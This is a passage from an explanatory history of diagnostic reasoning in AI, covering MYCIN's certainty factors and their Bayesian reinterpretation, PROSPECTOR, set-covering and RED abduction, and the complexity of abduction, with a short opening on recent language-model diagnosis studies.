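It is harder to tell how a language model treats a finding that its favoured diagnosis does not explain. INTERNIST-1's penalty was a number in a table, but nobody wrote such a table for GPT-5, so researchers have to alter the case and see how the model's diagnoses change. Buckley and colleagues did this with normal findings that a doctor has to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Such findings often contradict what some disease predicts. When the team deleted the important ones, models put the correct diagnosis first about 2–3 percentage points less often. The drop is small, perhaps because the rest of the case usually contained enough evidence.

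Weighing the alternatives also seems harder for the models than naming the most likely disease. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports how 32 models did on twenty blood cancer cases, which did not come from the journal. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis but 43.6% for reasoning about competing diagnoses.

Unlike INTERNIST-1, a language model can withdraw a conclusion, but it may not do so at the right times. Lopez and colleagues let each model choose a diagnosis and then presented an argument against it. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. When GPT-5 was wrong and the argument favoured the correct diagnosis, it switched in 86.4% of runs without extended reasoning but in 26.3% at a high reasoning setting. When it was right and the argument favoured a plausible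 wrong diagnosis, it kept its answer in 54.3% of runs without extended reasoning and in 93.8% with it.

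## MYCIN and separate measures of belief and disbelief

In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that identified the organism causing a serious infection and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge took the form of rules. For one rule, an expert agreed that if a bacterium is round, takes up the Gram stain and grows in chains, these observations support the conclusion "streptococcus" with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.7 were a probability, the probability that the organism was something else would have to be 0.3. The expert would not accept that, because nothing in the observations was evidence against streptococcus.

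Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that they first planned to attach probabilities to the rules and combine them with Bayes' theorem. They gradually gave this up and spent months reading philosophers on confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence that supports it. Because support for a hypothesis and support for its negation do not have to add up to 1, they gave belief and disbelief separate measures.

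The expert's complaint does not require abandoning probability. Suppose the observations raise the probability of streptococcus from 10% to 73%. The probability of some other organism then falls from 90% to 27%, and that 27% is doubt that existed before the observations. The expert was describing a change in belief, which the programmers mistook for a level of belief. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, point out that philosophers had made the same mistake. Rudolf Carnap used "degree of confirmation" in both senses and later apologized for it.

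### Rules that run from findings to conclusions

INTERNIST-1 had a profile of every disease, so it could penalize a disease for any important finding in the patient that the profile didn't list. Instead of profiles, MYCIN had rules that went from findings to conclusions, so an unexpected finding counted against an organism only if someone had written a rule that made it count.

To identify the organism responsible from a list of 120, MYCIN collected the relevant rules and tried to establish each rule's conditions, either from other rules or by asking the doctor. Every rule had a certainty factor between −1, if the conditions disproved the conclusion, and 1, if they proved it. When the conditions were themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the lowest factor among them. A rule with a factor of 0.9 and two conditions at 0.7 and 0.9 therefore contributed 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.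 If a condition had a factor of 0.2 or less, MYCIN dropped the rule, mainly to avoid asking the doctor questions that would hardly matter.

By the early 1980s MYCIN had about 500 rules, and few had negative certainty factors. Buchanan and Shortliffe suspected that this was because people naturally state evidence in a positive way. One of the exceptions counted 0.5 against *Cryptococcus*, a fungus that can cause meningitis. A patient with this fungus will often test positive for it in the spinal fluid, so a negative test is a failed prediction. But the negative test was only one of the rule's seven conditions. Another was that the patient had been to an area where a different fungal disease is common, so this rule did not apply to other patients even if they tested negative.

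In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) identified a more general gap. Suppose 90% of patients with some infection have a certain finding, and 10% of other patients have it. Its presence multiplies the odds of the infection by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Its absence must then multiply them by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A MYCIN rule with this finding as its condition raised belief when the finding was present and did nothing when it was absent. For the program to count the absence as evidence against the infection, the expert had to think of it and write a second rule.

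Experts also found the direction of the rules awkward. Heckerman's overview *The Certainty-Factor Model* cites psychological research showing that people are usually more comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause than the reverse. This makes sense in medicine, because the share of measles patients who get a rash is fairly stable, while the share of patients with a rash who have measles depends on how much measles is going around and how common other causes of a rash are.

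### The original certainty factor

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a measure of increased belief, MB, and a measure of increased disbelief, MD. With h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence:

> MB = ( P(h | e) − P(h) ) / ( 1 − P(h) ), if the evidence raises the probability of h, and otherwise 0
>
> MD = ( P(h) − P(h | e) ) / P(h), if the evidence lowers it, and otherwise 0
>
> CF = MB − MD

MB is the proportion of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. In the streptococcus example, the probability rises by 63 percentage points out of a possible 90, so MB is 0.7. The probability of "not streptococcus" falls by 63 points out of 90, so its MD is also 0.7. The evidence therefore counts against the negation rather than supporting it with a strength of 0.3.

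When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second removed its share of whatever doubt the first had left:

> combined MB = MB₁ + MB₂ × (1 − MB₁)

If two rules supported the same hypothesis with measures of belief of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.82. It combined the measures of disbelief in the same way, then subtracted the total disbelief from the total belief.

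This last step does not follow from the definitions. When they are applied strictly to mixed evidence, the answer depends on which piece comes first. Heckerman shows this with a hypothesis that starts at a probability of 40%, one finding with an MB of 0.7 and another with an MD of 0.5. Taking the favourable finding first raises the probability to 82%, and the other then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. Shortliffe and Buchanan sensibly thought that the order of the evidence should make no difference, so they adopted combining rules with that property and treated them as approximations.

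### Nine rules against one

The subtraction caused trouble in use. Suppose eight or nine rules support an organism, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8. Their combined MB comes to about 0.999. Now a single contrary rule of 0.8 applies:

> CF = 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

That is just below the threshold of 0.2, so MYCIN treated the organism as though there were no real evidence for it. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions.

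MB cannot exceed 1. After the first few rules it is already close to that limit, so another strong rule adds only a few thousandths. The contrary rule starts from zero and keeps its full 0.8. So although MYCIN had few rules that could count against a hypothesis, those few carried too much weight once the favourable evidence was strong.

Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula for combining a positive factor with a negative one. If X and Y are the two factors, the new rule was:

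> CF = (X + Y) / ( 1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y| )

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. The result is still modest when the two sides are nearly equal. For example, 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. The change also let the program store a single running total for each hypothesis, instead of keeping belief and disbelief apart, and add new evidence in any order.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

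Van Melle's formula was a repair, but it turned out to have a justification that nobody had used in designing it. Heckerman's reinterpretation, published in 1986, starts from the likelihood ratio L, which here compares the hypothesis with its negation. He sets:

> CF = (L − 1) / L, if L is at least 1
>
> CF = L − 1, if L is less than 1

With this reading, MYCIN's revised way of combining rules follows exactly from Bayes' theorem. In the example of nine rules against one, a certainty factor of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, because 999/1,000 is 0.999. A factor of −0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 0.2. Multiplying the ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, which converts back to a certainty factor of 199/200, or 0.995.

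In the general case, a positive factor X corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − X), and a negative factor Y corresponds to a ratio of 1 + Y. The product of these ratios is (1 + Y)/(1 − X). If this is above 1, the corresponding certainty factor is 1 − (1 − X)/(1 + Y), which equals (X + Y)/(1 + Y). Since Y is negative, 1 + Y equals 1 − |Y|, which is van Melle's denominator.

Likelihood ratios make the original subtraction look worse. A belief of 0.999 and a disbelief of 0.8 are close on MYCIN's scale, but they correspond to likelihood ratios of 1,000 for the hypothesis and 5 against it, so the favourable evidence was 200 times as strong as the contrary evidence.

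A factor of 0.995 does not mean a probability of 99.5%. If the prior odds of the organism were 1 to 100, a likelihood ratio of 200 makes them 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

Multiplying the ratios here requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second requirement is very hard to meet when there are several possible organisms. Suppose the cause is A, B or C, all equally likely at the start, and there are two tests. Each test is positive in 90% of infections with A, 90% with B and 10% with C, and the tests are independent for each organism. If A is absent, each test has an average chance of 50% of being positive, so each positive result, taken alone, favours A by a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Multiplying the ratios for two positives gives 3.24. But the chance of two positives without A is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%,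 so the correct ratio is 0.81/0.41, or about 2. If A is absent, the first positive result makes B much more likely than C, so a second positive is less surprising than the 50% figure implies.

Rodney Johnson proved that, under the two conditions together, when exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, the calculation is consistent only if at most one observation affects each hypothesis. MYCIN constantly violated this limit by applying more than one observation to the same hypothesis.

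Heckerman also shows that the network of rules has to be a tree, with no finding reaching a conclusion by two routes. He illustrates the problem with news coverage of the Chernobyl disaster. If radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths all come from one telephone interview, they are much weaker evidence than three independent reports would be, but MYCIN-style rules count each one in full either way. Such rules also cannot express explaining away, in which confirming one cause of an effect makes its other causes less probable.

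MYCIN's builders knew about the double counting, which came partly from a deliberate choice. Doctors often lack a test result, so the team wrote overlapping rules that could still identify the right organism without it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, acknowledges that this overlap conflicted with the independence assumptions. When all the results were available, the program could use the same information twice. Buchanan and Shortliffe's remedy was to put related findings into one rule where possible and to lower the certainty factors of rules that overlapped.

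### Weight of evidence and PROSPECTOR

Horvitz and Heckerman trace the use of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to Peirce, who proposed it in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence because its values add like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good later arrived at it independently, and Good wrote about it at length from 1950 on.

In base-10 logarithms, the nine favourable rules together weigh 3, since 1,000 is 10³. The contrary rule weighs about −0.7. The sum is 2.3, the logarithm of 200. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of 0. The total has no ceiling, so the ninth strong rule adds as much as the first.

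The weight of evidence measures how strongly a surprising finding counts for or against a hypothesis. A finding with a probability of 1% under the hypothesis has a weight of −1 if its probability is 10% when the hypothesis is false, and +1 if that probability is 0.1%, even though it is equally surprising under the hypothesis in both cases. GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA, a program for diagnosing indigestion, used weights of evidence directly and displayed them to explain its conclusions to doctors.

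PROSPECTOR, which the research institute SRI developed to advise geologists on where to look for minerals, used likelihood ratios. It represented each type of ore deposit as a network of rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978, *PROSPECTOR*). The method came from *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976). Each rule had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent. In the earlier example of a finding that 90% of infected patients and 10% of others have, the two ratios would be 9 and 1/9. A PROSPECTOR expert therefore had to consider, for every rule, how much a failed prediction should count, which a MYCIN expert could leave out without noticing.

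This approach required experts to estimate more numbers, which were not always consistent. Suppose a geologist judges that the probability of a deposit is 50% if a certain rock is present and 10% if it is absent, and that the rock is present at half of all sites. The overall probability of a deposit must then be 30%, so a separate estimate of 20% would contradict the others. Experts often made such inconsistent estimates, and PROSPECTOR accommodated them with adjustments that departed from Bayes' theorem.

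Shortliffe considered something similar for MYCIN. In January 1976 he wrote an internal memo outlining five alternatives to certainty factors, and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already performing well.

### Adams's critique

Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, published the first analysis. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that much of the supposed alternative to probability theory was probability theory with hidden assumptions. MYCIN's rule for combining two measures of belief follows from probability theory if the findings are independent both among patients without the disease and in the population as a whole.

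Those assumptions limit the numbers an expert may give. If a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and one finding supports it with an MB of 0.7, a second finding that also favours the disease must have an MB below 0.04, or the probability of the disease will exceed 1. If one finding proves the disease, no other independent finding can have diagnostic value. Nobody had told the experts about these limits. Heckerman's reading removes this difficulty because he does not assume independence in the whole population.

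Adams's other main objection still holds under the reinterpretation. MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, but the ranking can be wrong because the factors measure a change in belief and leave out where each hypothesis started. Suppose the evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks first. On Heckerman's definition the factors would be about 0.56 and 0.94, which gives the same wrong order.

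The team's defence was that every prior probability is small when there are many possible organisms. That is reasonable for organisms, though some are much more common than others. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior probability of at least 50%.

MYCIN's certainty factors also combined the evidence for an infection with its seriousness. *Pseudomonas* is an aggressive bacterium that often kills burned patients and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered treating it. INTERNIST-1's import similarly combined improbability with medical seriousness. Buchanan and Shortliffe eventually decided that certainty factors were better understood as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion, and they called their own theoretical justification "flawed".

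### The evaluation of MYCIN's advice

The program nevertheless gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had chosen from hospital records. The team gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

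Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his or her own choice or thought it a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
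|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the judges wanted a combination of drugs. The hospital doctors also covered every organism, but they tended to prescribe several drugs at once to do it. In six cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

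The blind judging makes this a stronger test than most expert systems of the time received. But the best faculty member had 50 acceptable ratings, only two fewer than MYCIN, and ten cases are too few to show that the program was better. They do support the conclusion that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at choosing drugs for this one disease. The team had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did.

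### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN did surprisingly well for a program with such doubtful arithmetic. Adams suggested that its chains of reasoning were too short for the errors to build up. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, added that most conclusions depended on a single rule, so MYCIN often didn't have to combine evidence from different rules.

The team had argued about certainty factors in 1976, while Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules. Yu gave many of the rules small factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, expecting several weak clues to add up. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, just below the threshold, so small differences in this range could decide whether MYCIN considered an organism. Clancey objected that he could not understand how something could be evidence for a conclusion that the program still treated as unknown.

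In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases, rounding the certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales. MYCIN normally divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 steps. With five steps, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases where the organisms changed, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment changed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
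| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are a subset of those in the column before it. Even on the crudest scale, where every factor was 0, 0.5 or 1, the treatment stayed the same in seven cases out of ten. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could identify a different organism and still recommend the right drug. The good results in the blinded evaluation are therefore weak evidence for certainty factors as a way of weighing hypotheses. They are better evidence about the rules and about how much error the choice of antibiotics can tolerate.

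Heckerman's work on Pathfinder gave him reason to disagree with some researchers' broader conclusion that the method of combining evidence hardly matters in a large expert system. Pathfinder distinguished 51 diseases of the lymph nodes and originally used a method related to certainty factors. The team switched it to a simple form of Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

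Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* followed this up with a formal test. He gave three methods the same probabilities from the expert and compared their conclusions with the expert's own. The simple Bayesian method, which assumes that findings are independent only within each disease, did better than a method close to MYCIN's, which also assumes they are independent when the disease is absent. He warned against extending the result to other fields. Pathfinder had to distinguish 51 diseases, some harmless and some fatal if missed, so it had much less room for error than a program choosing between a few antibiotics.

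## Explaining all the findings with the fewest causes

INTERNIST-1 and MYCIN scored each hypothesis separately, but sometimes it takes two diseases to explain a patient's findings. INTERNIST-1 diagnosed such diseases one at a time, so a wrong first choice could make the later ones wrong too. Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983), in *Diagnostic expert systems based on a set covering model*, treated whole sets of disorders as the hypotheses. They adapted the set covering problem from mathematics, which involves choosing sets from a collection so that together they contain every item on a list.

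Peng and Reggia (1986), in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, describe a diagnostic problem in four parts: the possible disorders, the possible findings, a causal relation that pairs each disorder with the findings it may, but need not, cause, and the findings present. A cover is a set of disorders that can together cause every finding present.

### Why the rules must express causes

Pople's 1973 procedure ran logical rules backward, from an observation to something that would imply it. Finin and Morris (1989), in *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis*, show that something can imply an observation without explaining it. "If the engine knocks, its timing is bad" may be a good rule for a mechanic, but a program that runs it backward will give the knocking as an explanation of the bad timing, when the bad timing causes the knocking.

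Their other example is the statement "2 + 2 = 4 and the car will not start," which implies that the car will not start. If any implication counted as an explanation, a program could explain every observation by joining it to a piece of arithmetic.

Finin and Morris therefore require abductive rules to express causes. Most of MYCIN's rules ran from findings to conclusions, like the rule about knocking, so running them backward would not have produced explanations. INTERNIST-1 also broke this requirement when it used hepatic encephalopathy to explain low potassium, because low potassium can help cause the encephalopathy. A program cannot tell from a rule's form whether it is causal, so the people who write the rules have to know.

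### Three standards of simplicity

A patient's findings usually have many covers, some of them absurdly large. Peng and Reggia compare several ways of choosing a cover. The following example simplifies an imaginary car-repair table from Finin and Morris.

| Disorder | Poor mileage | Stalls when cold | Poor power | Smell of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty carburettor chip | may cause | may cause | may cause | – |
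| Fuel leak | may cause | – | – | may cause |
| Faulty temperature sensor | – | may cause | – | – |

Suppose a car has poor mileage and stalls when cold, but has normal power and no smell of fuel. Five sets of disorders cover the two findings: the chip alone, the leak with the sensor, the chip with either of the others, and all three. The criteria select different sets:

- Minimality asks for the fewest disorders, which leaves only the chip.
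- Irredundancy asks that no disorder can be removed without leaving a finding uncovered. The chip passes, and so does the pair of leak and sensor.
- Relevance asks only that each disorder can cause at least one of the findings present. All five covers pass. If the car's only problem were stalling, any cover that included the leak would fail.

Now suppose the mechanic also smells fuel. Only the leak can cause the smell, so the chip no longer covers the findings by itself, and every cover must include the leak. The leak and the chip together form a cover that is both minimal and irredundant, and so do the leak and the sensor.

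The smell has also weakened the case for the chip. The leak accounts for the poor mileage, so the chip is needed only to explain the stalling, which the sensor explains too. The leak plus either the chip or the sensor makes two disorders, so counting disorders cannot decide between them. Counting also ignores the car's normal power, which is evidence against the chip if a faulty chip usually reduces power.

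Reggia's program updated its list of covers as each finding came in, without writing out every combination. In Finin and Morris's full table, poor mileage has six possible causes and stalling when cold has three, two of which also cause poor mileage. After both findings, the program stores something like "either the choke or the chip, or else the sensor with one of four others". If the headlights also fail, it adds "and either a bad fuse or a short circuit". This short description covers twelve hypotheses, four with two disorders and eight with three. Finin and Morris think doctors talk about combinations of diseases in much the same way.

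The early work mostly used minimality. Peng and Reggia came to prefer irredundancy because two common disorders may be a better explanation than one very rare disorder, and minimality rules out the pair regardless of how common each disorder is. Researchers who diagnosed faulty circuits by looking for inconsistencies also arrived at irredundancy.

### When the most probable cover is not the smallest

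Peng and Reggia then used probability to check these preferences. They gave each disorder a prior probability, and they gave each pair of a disorder and a finding it can cause a strength, which is the probability that the disorder, if present, causes the finding. This can be lower than the probability that a patient with the disorder has the finding, because something else may have caused the finding.

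Lin and Goebel (1990) objected in *Integrating probabilistic, taxonomic and causal knowledge in abductive diagnosis* that one can usually observe only that a disorder and a finding occur together, not that one caused the other. They argued that the ordinary conditional probability is a good approximation when the finding is much more common among people with the disorder than among people in general.

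The calculation assumes that disorders occur independently, that a causal strength stays the same whatever other disorders are present, and that no finding occurs without a cause. A set of disorders then fails to produce a finding only if every member fails:

> P(finding | disorders) = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the strengths with which the disorders cause that finding. The score of a set D is the product of three quantities:

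> score(D) = P(D produces all the findings present) × P(D produces none of the absent findings) × (prior odds of each disorder in D, multiplied together)

The ratio of two scores equals the posterior odds of the two sets. Each set stands for the claim that its disorders are present and all others are absent.

In the car example, suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 for a faulty chip and 1 to 20 for each of the other disorders. The faulty chip causes each of its three findings with strength 0.8. The leak causes poor mileage with strength 0.9 and a smell with strength 0.8, and the sensor causes stalling with strength 0.9.

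| Case and cover | Findings present | Findings absent | Prior odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smell: chip | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.000128 |
| No smell: leak and sensor | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.000405 |
| Smell: leak and chip | 0.627 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.0000063 |
| Smell: leak and sensor | 0.648 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.00162 |

Without the smell, the pair is about three times as probable as the chip, although it would have failed the minimality criterion. With the smell, the two pairs that tied on simplicity differ in probability by a factor of about 260. Most of this difference comes from the sensor's prior odds, which are 50 times better than the chip's. The failed prediction of poor power contributes another factor of 5.

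In Peng and Reggia's example, a pair of common disorders is over 300 times as probable as a single rare one. They conclude that preferring the explanation with the fewest disorders is a good guide only if all the disorders are rare and about equally common, and if causal strengths are fairly high. They note that in medicine both prior probabilities and causal strengths can vary by a factor of a million.

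Requiring irredundancy works better but can also miss the most probable explanation. Peng and Reggia's example includes an uncommon disorder that can cause both findings, though it causes the second only 10% of the time. Adding a common disorder that causes the second finding 90% of the time makes the hypothesis more than one and a half times as probable, even though the first disorder alone covers both findings. A third set is more probable than either, but in other cases a redundant cover may be the most probable. Their remedy was to find a few of the most probable irredundant covers and then check similar sets with an extra disorder.

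Relevance is the safest of the three criteria, because adding a disorder that can cause none of the findings present can raise the score only if its prior probability is above 50%. But it rules out too few covers to be much use by itself.

### RED and the indispensable hypotheses

John Josephson and his colleagues at Ohio State University built RED, a program for hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, the laboratory has to know whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would react with the donor's red cells. Technologists mix the patient's serum with sample cells that carry known antigens (chemical structures on the cell surface), then record which mixtures react and how strongly. RED inferred from these reactions which antibodies the patient had.

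The second version, RED-2, had 54 detailed hypotheses, which allow about 18 quadrillion combinations. Josephson, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (1986), in *Abduction by Classification and Assembly*, explain how it avoided searching them all. It began with a hierarchy of antibodies, from general types to specific ones, and ruled out whole branches at a time. Each hypothesis that survived came with a plausibility rating and a list of the reactions it could explain. The program then assembled an explanation:

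1. It chose an unexplained reaction, the most significant one if it could tell.
2. It added the most plausible hypothesis that explained this reaction. If no surviving hypothesis did, it marked the reaction as unexplainable.
3. It worked out what the combination now explained and repeated the first two steps until it could explain nothing more.
4. It went through the parts from least to most plausible and removed any that the explanation did not need.
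5. It tested each remaining part by taking it out and trying to complete the explanation without it. If this was impossible, the part was indispensable.
6. It kept only the indispensable parts, rebuilt the explanation around them, and again removed anything superfluous.

A hypothesis is indispensable if it explains something that no other plausible hypothesis can. Josephson and colleagues regarded these hypotheses as the most certain, and starting from them can change the final explanation.

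Suppose a mechanic used the same method on the car with poor mileage, stalling and a smell of fuel, but this time rated the sensor most plausible, the chip next and the leak last. The mechanic starts with the poor mileage and picks the chip over the leak. The chip also explains the stalling. The mechanic then adds the leak to explain the smell. Neither cause can be dropped without leaving a finding unexplained, but only the leak is indispensable, since the sensor could replace the chip. The mechanic therefore rebuilds the explanation from the leak, which already accounts for the poor mileage, and picks the sensor to explain the stalling. The mechanic had first chosen the chip to explain the mileage, before finding that the leak was needed anyway.

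Josephson and colleagues justify removing superfluous parts with probability. A combined hypothesis is true only if all its parts are present, so dropping one makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. This is consistent with Peng and Reggia's finding that adding a redundant disorder can make a hypothesis more probable, because the two groups mean different things by a hypothesis. For Peng and Reggia, leaving out a disorder means that it is absent, which may be less probable than its presence. RED's shorter answer is therefore safer only if the doctor doesn't read it as a complete list of the patient's antibodies.

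RED-2 also had to handle antibodies that cannot occur together. If the best available explanation of a reaction conflicted with something already in the combination, the program added the explanation and removed whatever conflicted with it. Josephson and colleagues admit that this seems "little more than a clever trick", and that it could force the program to search a huge number of combinations.

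The team tested RED on twenty cases and reported that its answers were almost always clinically acceptable, even in complex cases. The result is encouraging, but twenty cases is a small sample, and an acceptable answer may not be the best one. In rare cases, RED had trouble with incompatible antibodies, or it named many antibodies when the preferred answer was fewer antibodies that were each less plausible.

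Josephson and Josephson (1994), in *Two RED systems*, point out that RED used no recognizably deductive or probabilistic method, and they suggest that its reasoning goes beyond both frameworks. RED's performance shows that a program can combine evidence usefully without calculating probabilities. But a seven-point plausibility rating may simply be a rough probability, so the suggestion that RED's reasoning goes beyond both frameworks needs more support.

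### What makes the search hard

RED's success raised the question of whether the same approach would work on larger problems. In *The Computational Complexity of Abduction*, Bylander, Allemang and colleagues (1991) studied how the number of steps needed grows as hypotheses and findings are added. They called a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square of the problem's size. They showed that many kinds of abduction are NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method always solves in a polynomial number of steps.

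Finding one irredundant cover is easy if each disorder explains the same findings whatever else is present. The program starts with every disorder on the list and checks each in turn, dropping it if the rest still cover the findings. One pass is enough because a disorder needed in a larger set is still needed after others are dropped. The method also works if disorders can explain more together than separately, as when two antibodies that each cause a weak reaction together cause a strong one.

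Finding the *smallest* cover is NP-hard, even in this simple setting. Peng and Reggia had rejected this criterion as a poor guide to probability, and it is also much harder to compute than the one they preferred.

Bylander and colleagues found an exception for a criterion that prefers explanations with fewer and more plausible parts. If no two hypotheses are equally plausible, a program can consider them from least to most plausible, dropping each one it doesn't need to explain the findings. No other explanation will be better on both counts, but some can be better on one and worse on the other. In an example with five hypotheses and four findings, this method returns the first, third and fourth most plausible hypotheses, although the second and fifth would have been enough. RED made the same kind of mistake when it listed too many antibodies. Deciding whether another equally good explanation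 exists by this criterion is still NP-hard.

Hypotheses that exclude one another make things worse, because it becomes NP-hard to find out whether any explanation exists at all. Suppose two switches, X and Y, may each be stuck on or stuck off, and there are three findings:

- X stuck on or Y stuck on would explain the first.
- X stuck off or Y stuck on would explain the second.
- X stuck on or Y stuck off would explain the third.

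A program that starts with the second finding might choose "X stuck off". The first finding then requires "Y stuck on", and nothing is left to explain the third. The program has to go back and choose "X stuck on", although it had no reason to reject "X stuck off" at first. This is trivial with two switches, but forty switches have about a trillion combinations. The proof turns a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into this kind of diagnosis. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of incompatible hypotheses, and each condition becomes a finding with up to three possible explanations. The problem is hard even if the number of incompatible pairs grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

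Cancellation causes similar trouble. One disease may raise the acidity of a patient's blood while another lowers it, so a patient with both may have a normal reading. Adding a disease can therefore leave a finding unexplained that the smaller set explained. The easy method fails because all the diseases together may cancel each other's effects. Even checking an explanation for unnecessary diseases becomes hard, since one disease may be there only to offset another that is itself unnecessary.

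In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed a more general version in which the background knowledge can be any set of statements in propositional logic. An explanation must be consistent with these statements and, together with them, imply the observations. Deciding whether one exists is harder still, on standard assumptions, because even checking a single candidate is difficult. If the knowledge consists only of Horn clauses, simple rules that make checking easy, the problem is still NP-complete, among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Horn clauses can state that two things never occur together. If the rules cannot express such exclusions, the problem becomes easy, because a program can assume every hypothesis at once and check whether the observations follow.

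The later paper *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* (2008) classifies in more detail how hard it is to find an explanation under many restrictions on the background knowledge, hypotheses and observations. Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) found algorithms that are faster than exhaustive search for some of the intractable cases, including one at the higher level of difficulty that Eiter and Gottlob identified.

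Abduction can still be practical. RED usually ruled out most antibodies before it began combining them. If six of the 54 hypotheses remain, there are only 64 combinations to consider. It also helps that laboratories design the blood tests to tell antibodies apart, and that patients rarely have more than a few antibodies. Another approach is to limit the number of disorders in each explanation. A list of 500 diseases has 124,750 pairs, which a computer can check one by one. Lin and Goebel exploited the fact that a patient usually has few findings compared with the number of diseases in the program. The work in their algorithm grew exponentially with the number of findings to explain, but only polynomially with the size of the knowledge base.

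Bylander and colleagues stress that the problem itself is difficult, however it is represented. More medical knowledge may even slow the search if it adds exclusions and cancellations between hypotheses. Knowledge that rules hypotheses out is much more useful.

### Findings that no disorder caused

Peng and Reggia assume that no finding occurs without a disorder to cause it, so their formula gives a score of zero to any set of disorders that leaves even one finding unexplained. INTERNIST-1 deducted at most 40 points for an unexplained finding, depending on the finding's import.

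Laboratories make mistakes, patients misremember and some symptoms mean nothing. If a healthy person takes fifty independent tests, each with a 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If a program must explain every finding, and some disorder on its list can cause the false one, it will diagnose a disorder the person does not have. If no disorder on the list can cause it, the program will find no explanation, even if it could explain all the other findings.

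One can relax the assumption by giving each finding a small probability of occurring for some other reason. Suppose the car has all four findings: poor mileage, stalling, poor power and a smell of fuel. The chip explains the first three very well, and the question is whether to add a leak to explain the smell. With the earlier numbers, the answer depends on how often a car smells of fuel for an unrelated reason, such as a spill at the petrol station:

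| Chance of an unrelated smell | More probable explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chip and leak, with certainty |
| 1 in 100 | Chip and leak, by about 5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | Chip alone, by about 2 to 1 |

An odd finding justifies diagnosing a second disorder only if that disorder is a more probable source of the finding than chance or error. Requiring a diagnosis to explain every finding assumes that the chance of an unrelated finding is zero, which is reasonable for a reliable test but not for a vague complaint.

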